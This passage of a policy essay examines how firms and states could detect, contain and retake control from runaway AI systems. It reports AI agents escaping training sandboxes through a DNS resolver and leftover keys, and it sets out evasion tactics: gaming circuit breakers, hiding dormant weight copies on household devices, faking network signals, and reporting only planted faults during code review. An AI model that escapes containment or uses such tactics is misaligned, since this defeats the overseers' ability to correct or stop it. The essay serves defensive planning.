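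After an automatic stop, a tax office can wait a day and a pensions office can repeat last month's payments. Services such as ambulance dispatch can do neither, so their safe state is skilled people doing the work by hand. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

Automatic stops are weakest against an AI system that is trying to evade them. In the medicine market, an agent that kept total orders 25% above normal would never trip even the 30% threshold, but in four weeks it could hoard a week's supply for the whole country. A second limit, on the running total of excess orders, would catch the hoarding after eight days if it tripped at two days' supply.

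The agent could respond by raising orders so gradually that the higher levels counted as normal when the breaker checked them. This is a reason to compare orders with the medicine that patients collect. The agent could also repeatedly trip the breaker on purpose until tired officials raised the threshold or switched the breaker off.

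## Retaking control of a firm or a sector

A circuit breaker can stop AI agents before anyone understands what they were doing. People then have to find the cause, remove it and retake control. The five steps are noticing the problem, deciding how serious it is, containing it, neutralizing it and restoring service. Security teams follow much the same order after an ordinary cyberattack, although the intruder in those cases is seldom also running the victim's daily operations.

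### Noticing and deciding

The people affected by a loss of control may not learn of it for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

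Staff who notice something odd also need to know when to treat it as an emergency. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in July 2025, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Each AI company handled escalation differently, and governments had not agreed on the best warning signs. The researchers recommend fixed escalation procedures and regular drills.

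Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, is a US think tank. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where these indicators appear and how often:

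| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

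The levels work better for tracking a trend over months than for deciding what to do in an emergency. For example, the attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4. Corrections have already failed by level 5, so it would be too late to start an emergency plan then.

A duty officer could use a simpler rule and stop the system if the chance of a real loss of control, multiplied by the harm that stopping would prevent, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose a software company would lose $200,000 by halting its agents for an afternoon and $50 million from a runaway. It should halt them if the chance of a runaway is above 0.4%, so almost any unexplained alert would justify halting them. If switching off a region's dispatching AI would cause $1 billion of damage and a runaway would cause $5 billion,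 the threshold is 20%. Officials would need much better evidence, and any runaway would continue while they collected it.

### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much of society's infrastructure they disrupt. He wants more severe measures to require higher authority, but he does not name an office to authorize each class.

| Class | What responders restrict | Who authorizes it | Main cost |
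|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to one data centre | The company, without outside help | Lost work at one site |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions, networks, robots | National authorities | Disruption for everyone who relies on them |
| 2 | Power and production across a wide area | The highest political authority | Loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

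In class 0, the software company might isolate some machines and watch the rest more closely. Gruetzemacher expects few cases where responders need to shut down just two or three data centres. If closing one is not enough, the system has probably spread widely, and responders will have to go straight to national measures. Class 1 measures are also designed for a system that depends on infrastructure the authorities can find and control, so one that had moved to household devices might survive them.

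For class 2, Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but he concedes that responders may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. He also suggests that operators might need standing orders to shut down if they cannot contact the people in charge. That rule would be dangerous for most countries, because a long telephone failure could then cause a national blackout.

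The ladder suits a firm better than an essential sector. Each class works by taking away something the AI needs, such as computers, networks or electricity, and when the AI is running the power stations, the public needs those things too.

### Finding what the system left behind

Containment stops an AI system from extending its reach, but the system may still exist. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift containment before neutralizing the system, they return to roughly where they started. They may even be worse off, because the system now has data on how people respond.

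After an accidental loss, neutralizing the agents can be as simple as switching off the mechanism they used to coordinate. An adversarial AI, however, may prepare for the search. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical examples, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the emergency appears to be ending, the program restarts the model with a prompt that the AI wrote before containment. The model would run very slowly, and breaking into so many devices would take long preparation. Much less preparation can be enough to take control of a cluster, as a second OpenAI model did in July 2026 using only leftover keys.

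A dormant copy does nothing that a monitor could detect, so a month without alerts is weak evidence that no copies remain. If an AI has hidden 20 copies and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A second search with the same success rate raises it to 82%, and a third to 98%. These figures assume that the searches are independent. If all three use the same tool, they may all miss the same copy.

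Responders will not know how many copies of the AI there are, but they can estimate the number by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 12 copies, the other finds 10 and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 different copies, so about one is probably left. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Unlike fish, an adversarial AI may deliberately hide copies from both teams, which makes the estimate more likely to be too low.

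The surest remedy is to replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that a whole society would do this unless the damage were close to existential, but a single firm can. Maersk rebuilt its Windows systems from scratch after the NotPetya cyberattack. He also discusses using another AI to hunt down the rogue one. That AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which makes it a poor choice for a firm that has just lost control of one system.

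### Rebuilding and checking

A firm that rebuilds has to do things in the right order, or the old problem can get into the new systems.

1. **Start with a small trusted core.** Engineers set up a few new or wiped machines, using software from before the incident, and keep them off the old network.
2. **Replace every credential.** This includes the keys that machines use to identify themselves to each other, as well as staff passwords. Engineers should issue the new ones only on clean machines, because agents that are still on the old network could read them there.
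3. **Restore data and code from backups.** The backups must be older than the first compromise, which may be much earlier than the first alert. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet a month before the alert of 27 June, so a backup from mid-June would have looked safe without being safe.
4. **Reconnect one service at a time.** AI agents come back last, in a mode where they can propose actions but not carry them out.

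Meanwhile, people do the essential work. A software company can stop releasing updates, leave its customers on the last version from before the incident, and have engineers fix urgent faults by hand.

An AI model may have no clean copy to restore. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes later tampering, but if training gave the model a harmful aim, the checkpoint may have it too.

The hardest checks are those for which the firm would normally use AI, but some checks don't need it. For example, engineers can compute a hash of each installed program (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) and compare it with a printed list. A match shows that the program has not changed since someone made the list, but not that it was safe then.

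Reading the source code can also miss a back door. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a machine can run, could add a back door to other programs and to later versions of itself without leaving a trace in the source code. Engineers can test for this with a second, unrelated compiler. They use it to build the suspect compiler from its source code, then use the result to build the same source code again. If the final program differs from the suspect compiler, they need to explain the difference.

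A large codebase is too long for people to read, so a firm may still have to use AI to check it. The firm should choose another developer's model, run it on machines that the suspect agents never touched, and plant known faults in the code to see how many the model finds. A model that finds 45 out of 50 planted faults will probably catch about 90% of similar ones. But Kim and colleagues found that different developers' models often make the same mistakes. A hostile model that recognised the planted faults could also report only those.

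People should therefore read a random sample of the files that the AI has passed. If they find no faults in 300 files, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the files contain a fault that a reader would spot. In a codebase of 100,000 files, there could still be several hundred faulty ones, and an adversary may need only one. Staff should read all the code that controls permissions, logs and shutdown.

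### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how a firm decides when to restart training. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from repeated trials and rewards. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates that pause to late July. The largest planned run stayed on hold, although Forkast reported that some lower-risk training had resumed.

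The new safeguards failed on 20 September. An unreleased model was working on a training task that involved looking up information. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that converts website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand; OpenAI's August targets allowed staff 30 minutes.

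OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. It decided to resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own system to look for others. It added blocks in two independent layers. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with changes intended to make the next model behave better. This avoids restoring a checkpoint that may have the same tendency.

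OpenAI has since made its research systems easier to stop. According to its *Control Room*, staff can halt any research job from one place, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds of their decision. Output also stops if the control system goes down. 日本時事新聞 reports that the halt works on the computers that run the model, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

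A fast halt would have helped in September only if somebody had ordered it or an automatic order had worked. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It trains frontier models offline and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these teams found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

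OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets the conditions for proceeding. A model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to public release, only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

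### Who decides that it is safe

Under all these rules, the firm that lost control decides when it has regained it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026, Associated Press) reports that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" in its added safeguards. The company loses time to its rivals every day it pauses, and it is judging safeguards it designed itself. It has also been wrong before. In July its agents were back on the internet within a day of a restart, and the September escape came after the two-week pause.

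A firm may also not know how much it has missed. Transluce, an independent research company, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

OpenAI can answer that its own engineers understand the systems best, and that another escape would harm it far more than a longer pause. It stopped its most valuable work twice without any public authority ordering it to. An internal safety group can examine its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are also taking part in the assessments described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work on site, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

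This is a good case for letting the company do the technical work, but a weaker one for giving it the final decision. OpenAI announced the outside assessments on 16 November, more than six weeks after training had resumed. In aviation, different organisations do these two jobs. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing designed the changes, but the US aviation regulator decided when the aircraft could fly again and kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI regulator would need enough expertise to judge whether a restart was safe, and few governments have that today.

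### What governments can order

The most direct American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still before Congress in August, according to Forkast. Without a dedicated law, the US government has to adapt other powers, as the Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models. The government may also be reluctant to act. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

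California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The September escape probably met neither test, so the law might not have required a report. The law also gives the state no power to stop a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI can have two thresholds for the same event.

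China has broader powers because one law covers many kinds of emergency. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. During the response, officials can close sites, restrict the use of equipment and order repairs to power, water and communications. The law has no procedure specifically for runaway AI, so officials would have to decide during the crisis which measures applied.

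Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed at the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them by restarting against its auditor's advice would not be breaking the law.

| Measure | Status | Power to stop an AI system | Help for a sector that has to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
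| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress on 19 August 2026 | The bill's purpose, if it passes | A shutdown alone would stop the service |
| California's incident reporting | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | Early warning, if the incident qualifies |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Revised version in force since 1 November 2024 | Broad, but not written for AI | Powers to order repairs and use reserves |
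| White House audits | Auditors due by 31 December 2026, minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | None | May find weaknesses in the companies that supply the AI |

None of the four provides people who can run a service without its AI. American electricity law has the same gap. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to grid operators. The definition of such an emergency covers malicious electronic acts, magnetic storms and physical attacks, so it might not cover agents that ran out of control by accident. The secretary's older power to give orders during electricity shortages probably would cover them. But under either power, the secretary can only give orders to the staff the utilities still have.

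Staffing one control-room desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. In a region with ten utilities, each with three desks, running everything by hand would take about 126 dispatchers. If each utility has kept only two supervisors, the region has 20 people to do that work.

Twenty people could retake one utility at a time. Engineers would first cut the data links between utilities, so that agents at one could not break back into another. Thirteen dispatchers would then run the first utility by hand while engineers rebuilt its systems, before moving on to the next. If each utility took two weeks, the region would be back under human direction in 20 weeks. Until then, only seven supervisors would be left to watch the utilities still running on AI. That might be enough after an accidental loss of control, but an adversarial system would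 have months to react.

A government that wanted a faster recovery would have to prepare in advance. It could keep a reserve of trained dispatchers and give one regulator the authority to send them to any utility. The regulator would also need a list of the customers who must keep their power, and the final say on when each utility may use its AI again.

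## Isolating and retaking a country

A regulator can send dispatchers to a failing utility because the rest of the country still works. If AI systems control the whole country, help has to come from abroad, and foreign governments have no staff in its ministries or power stations. But they do control much of what the country imports, including its connections to the outside world.

### What the AI systems would need

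Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system depends on: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. A system operating across the world would need all five, but he thinks some could be enough for it to survive in one region. Cutting off a single import may therefore achieve little. The times below are rough estimates.

| Need | What outsiders control | How long the country might manage without it |
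|---|---|---|
| Data centres | New chips, replacement parts, rented computers abroad | Years, for chips already installed |
| Networks | Undersea cables, links through neighbours, satellite services | No stock is possible, but domestic networks keep working |
| Power | Imported fuel, large transformers | Days to months for fuel; far longer with hydroelectric or solar power |
| Production | Machine tools, chemicals, foreign factories | Weeks to years, depending on the product |
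| Robots | Batteries, motors, software updates | Unknown |

Payments are not on the list, but the country needs them to buy any of these things.

Chips wear out slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work more than 200 times. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, at that rate Meta would have lost only about a tenth of the chips in a year, and half would still have been working after six years. Chips may fail more often as they age, and cooling systems need parts too, but an export ban would still probably take years to shut down a data centre that already had its chips.

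Fuel runs out sooner. Most members of the International Energy Agency have to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Gas is harder to store, and Taiwan, which relies on it for over 40% of its electricity, has had storage for only about 11 days. But an AI that controls the grid can choose who gets electricity. Suppose a country under a fuel embargo has enough fuel for 30 days of normal use, and its data centres use 5% of its electricity. If the AI cut off everyone else, including hospitals, the same fuel could run the data centres for up to 600 days.

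Robots could be easier to stop if their makers prepared for it. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that work only while human-controlled infrastructure keeps renewing a cryptographic authorization, which the hardware checks. If the keys were held abroad, outsiders could disable a country's robots by not renewing the authorization. But few governments would want to buy robots that a foreign supplier could switch off during an ordinary dispute.

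### Blocking traffic and accounts

Quarantine is mostly a response to an adversarial loss of control. If a country's AI tax agents have gradually come to pursue the wrong targets but are not trying to spread, its neighbours would help more by lending tax inspectors than by closing the border.

Outsiders facing an adversary would probably start by refusing network traffic from the country and closing its accounts with foreign cloud companies. Both steps are quick to take and easy to undo. National internet shutdowns give some idea of how well they might work, although governments ordered those shutdowns from inside their own countries.

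On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's government told internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's routes to the outside disappeared within about half an hour. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Some people still got online by dialling in to foreign providers over phone lines. Service returned on 2 February.

Iran has gone further. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) describes two nationwide shutdowns in 2026, the second lasting 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell to a low of about 1% of normal. Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, which discarded it.

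Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026 took over two hours. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. An AI could have made two to four successive copies in that time, at the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that Air and colleagues measured. Foreign governments would probably need longer to cut a country off, because they would have to persuade every carrier at the other end of every cable.

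Some connections survived:

- **Satellites.** Activists had smuggled about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, into Iran since 2022. Jamming blocked up to 80% of their data in some areas, while others had little or no trouble.
- **Foreign hosting.** SabaIdea, an Iranian video company, kept five of its 15 blocks of addresses reachable through a foreign network. Iran could not block them without disrupting that network's other customers.
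- **Payments.** Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level near the start of the second shutdown to over 75% by the end, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The data cannot show whether households could reach their money.

Leaks like these could be enough for a model to escape. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. One satellite terminal sending 10 megabits a second would need about nine days to upload it, and 100 terminals would need just over two hours. But outsiders could close some routes that Iran could not. SpaceX, which wanted its terminals to work in Iran, could switch them off in a quarantine. The foreign network could drop SabaIdea as a customer.

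Iran built a domestic network that can run without the outside world, so an AI in a country with such a network could still coordinate its data centres after a complete cut. Outsiders would also struggle to check that the cut was working. During both shutdowns, Iran's networks announced their addresses to the world as usual. After each one ended, scans found 3.6 times as many computers as before, because equipment at the gateway was answering for machines that did not exist. An AI that controlled the gateway could fake such signals.

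### Exports, money and blockade

Stopping exports of chips and parts is the next step up. It works slowly, but it limits how fast the AI can add computers, and it harms ordinary people less than most alternatives.

Financial isolation harms them more, because importers of food and medicine use the same banks as everyone else. It is also seldom complete. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international transfers. But Russia kept selling oil, mainly to China and India.

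A blockade uses warships to stop trade, and other states may treat it as an act of war. The United States resumed one against Iran in July 2026 and sanctioned a shipping and oil-trading network (Schuler, *U.S. Intensifies Sanctions on Iranian Shipping Network as Naval Blockade Resumes*, 2026). By 19 October, Iran's main oil terminals had been empty for weeks (gCaptain, *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites*, 2026). But Iran was still exporting jet fuel and liquefied petroleum gas in concealed shipments (Arab News, *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows*, 2026). So even a powerful navy that stops most of a country's oil exports can miss some cargoes. Chip shipments are much smaller than tankers of fuel, and a country with land borders can import them by lorry.

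### How long isolation can last

North Korea is the best example of long isolation. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2017 the Council also limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year.

Other countries, companies and criminals broke the sanctions because they gained from doing so. UN experts repeatedly reported tankers transferring fuel to North Korean ships at sea. China remained North Korea's largest trading partner by far. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate. The United States had accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. North Korea also makes up for lost income by stealing. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

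Gruetzemacher calls leaving containment in place indefinitely the only sure way to neutralize a threat. North Korea shows that isolation can last for decades, but its isolation has never been complete. Incomplete sanctions can still do some good, because they make fuel and money scarcer. But a quarantine meant to stop copying fails if even one copy of the weights gets out, since that copy can produce any number of others. An AI-run country might also have more to offer its neighbours than North Korea does, such as cheap software or new medicines, so more of them would be tempted to trade with it.

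### Three options of last resort

If quarantine failed, governments might want to act against the AI everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that an AI is spreading worldwide and threatening a catastrophe.

**AI tools against the rogue system.** One design, "digital vermin", would copy itself into as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another is the hunter AI that Gruetzemacher also discusses, which might itself escape control. The hunter could have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on computers it had broken into. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they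 are speculative.

**Shutting down the internet.** Backbone companies could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Governments could also attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would require disabling over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some data would still get through by other routes. All of these methods would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and none would remove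 the AI.

**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates a pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which might protect many data centres, while long power lines pick up much more of the energy. The pulse could therefore harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

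Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to data centres, but these are the measures to consider first when the loss is confined to one country. He says that where specific targets can be identified, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than a pulse. A pulse would also not stay within one country. Producing strong fields over a country the size of Spain would take about five explosions, and each would also produce weaker fields well beyond the country's borders.

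Few people have studied these questions, and they often work together. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their agreement on some points is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

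In the first half, an unknown attacker took over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading worldwide and had started to seize factories.

In the first half, the players could not settle who was responsible for the attack, and almost every other decision depended on the answer. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China was behind it, but they needed China's help within days if it was a rogue AI, and they did not see how they could do both.

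They were also unsure which machines to shut down, and whether the government could do it. They had no agreed way to strike back at the AI, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Two groups discussed whether civilians should destroy infected machines, but neither reached agreement. Some steps seemed right whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services. All four groups wanted a private line of communication with China to be set up before any crisis.

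The exercise is good evidence that confusion about the cause could delay a quarantine. It is weaker evidence about whether a quarantine would work, because the fictional AI had already spread worldwide and nobody played the Chinese government. In the second half, the organizers also told the players that a rogue AI was responsible, which real officials might never know for certain.

### Hard cases

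Nuclear weapons limit what outsiders can do more than anything else. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. A country that has kept to that rule could lose its civil administration to AI while human officers still command its missiles. Foreign governments would need to talk to those officers before and during a quarantine, and should leave the officers' warning systems and hotlines connected. If the AI might control the missiles, a blockade would probably be too dangerous. Refusing traffic and exports would be safer, though not free of risk.

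If the AI controls food, water and electricity, it in effect holds the population hostage. Outsiders could allow humanitarian supplies through, but the AI might take a share. From 1996 the UN let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and an official inquiry found that Saddam Hussein's government had extracted about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges. People inside the country would have some leverage because they could refuse to repair power stations and data centres, which AI systems need workers to do until they become self-sufficient.

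Some officials may still run a ministry, a province or a dam. They are probably the best hope of retaking the country, because they can cut power to a data centre in person and tell outsiders what is happening. A total communications cut would isolate them, so outsiders should keep a few channels open. The AI might impersonate an official on any of those channels, which makes couriers and codes agreed in advance more useful than a video call. Foreign engineers and administrators could join the officials wherever they still had control and work outwards, restoring human control of one power station or ministry at a time. Each place would need a thorough clean-up before reconnecting to the others.

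A government may also deny that it has lost control, out of embarrassment or because it does not know. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl explosion until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Outsiders could ask ministers to prove that they are in charge, for example by switching off a data centre that inspectors choose that morning. A refusal would be weak evidence that they had lost control, since few governments would let foreigners choose what to shut down. An AI might also give up one data centre to keep the rest, so passing several unannounced tests would be more convincing than passing one.

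### A small state and a computing giant

Quarantine is most practical against a small country that imports most of what it uses. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, had only one undersea cable to the outside world when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. The repair took about five weeks, and satellites provided limited service in the meantime. A handful of companies could cut off a country like that within hours, and the loss of trade would barely affect most of the world. The islanders would suffer most, but other countries could afford to send them food and fuel for years.

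The United States would be much harder to isolate. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that the country had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers. Hospitals, banks and governments elsewhere run their services on American clouds, so refusing American traffic would shut down many of their systems. It would also cut them off from the companies best able to withdraw a faulty model.

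Outsiders would still have some leverage. The United States relies heavily on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, and those factories use machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes. But the chips already installed would last for years, and the United States might learn to make replacements in that time. It also has nuclear weapons and the world's most powerful navy, which rules out a blockade.

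Retaking the United States would therefore depend mostly on Americans who still controlled power stations, networks and military bases. Other countries could prepare by making sure their essential services can run without American computers. Otherwise they might be unable to impose even the mildest quarantine without losing those services.

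## The law and legitimacy of intervening in another state

Isolating a country, or entering it to help retake control, means interfering with a state that may not have asked for help. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he accepts that dealing with an entrenched AI system will require either coordination between states or unilateral violations of sovereignty.

Suppose AI agents run the ministries of a fictional country, Norland. For weeks, computers in its government data centres have been hacking banks, hospitals and power companies abroad. Norland's president says on television that all is well. Neighbouring states cannot tell whether she is in charge, whether she knows about the attacks, or whether the broadcast is real.

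### What needs a justification

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Customary law also bars states from coercing one another over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its form of government. Much of a quarantine breaks neither rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention.

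| Measure against Norland | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Refusing its network traffic, closing its accounts, stopping exports | Lawful unless a treaty forbids it, and many trade treaties have security exceptions |
| Hacking in to stop the agents, without serious damage | A breach of sovereignty in many states' view, though Britain denies that a separate rule of this kind exists for cyber operations |
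| Naval blockade | Use of force |
| Bombing a data centre | Use of force |

Hacking can also count as force. Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a growing number of states would treat a cyber operation as force if its effects were comparable to those of a physical attack, even if it only disabled computers. If the neighbours wiped Norland's payment system, they might therefore need the same justification as for an air strike.

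### Consent

A state may invite other states to intervene. Under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. The consent must come freely from someone entitled to speak for the state, normally the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister.

Norland's president has not consented to intervention. If an AI wrote her speech, or if she only repeated what her agents had told her, her denial is weak evidence, but doubts about her refusal do not give the neighbours consent.

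Someone other than the government in power might be able to consent to foreign intervention. In January 2017 Adama Barrow, who had won The Gambia's presidential election, was sworn in at its embassy in Senegal, and West African troops entered the country with his support after his predecessor refused to leave. Barrow had an election result and wide foreign recognition. A dam manager, who has neither, might be able to let foreign engineers into the dam but could not invite an army into the country.

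While people still ran Norland, it could have prepared for this by signing a treaty that named several officials who could call for help. An AI might later cancel the treaty in Norland's name, so withdrawal should require those officials to appear in person and should take effect only after a notice period. Lawyers disagree about whether a state's advance consent to force still holds if the government of the day objects.

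### The Security Council

The Security Council can act without Norland's consent once it finds a threat to international peace. It found that the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, so attacks on foreign hospitals would almost certainly qualify. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Council order measures short of force, such as cutting postal, telegraphic and radio communications, so it could require every UN member to disconnect Norland. Article 42 also lets it authorize force.

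The difficulty is getting the votes. A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A permanent member might do so to protect Norland as an ally, or because it suspects the other members of wanting to take the country over. If Norland were a permanent member, AI agents running its foreign ministry might control its veto. Norland would not have to abstain, because the duty to abstain from voting on one's own dispute does not apply to enforcement measures.

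### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, which it judged by their scale and effects. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any illegal use of force.

Most of what Norland's agents have done, such as stealing passwords and copying files, falls below the ICJ's threshold for an armed attack. Shutting down a power grid and thereby killing hospital patients would probably meet it. Freezing a country's banks is harder to classify. Norway considers that sabotaging a financial system may amount to force, but Buchan thinks economic harm alone should not count. States have been cautious in practice. After a 2022 cyberattack on its government networks, Albania considered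 asking its NATO allies for collective defence, but broke off relations with Iran instead.

**Imminence.** In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. Many states accept roughly this standard for using force against an attack that is about to happen. Others accept force only once an attack has begun. Few accept it against a threat that might develop later.

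Norland's attacks are already under way, so imminence matters mainly if the neighbours fear something worse. Some lawyers would ask whether the neighbours are about to lose their last chance to prevent that. This approach suits AI, because a model that can copy itself within an hour may soon be impossible to stop with a strike. But it could also justify bombing almost any country with a capable model on the basis of a guess about what the copies would do.

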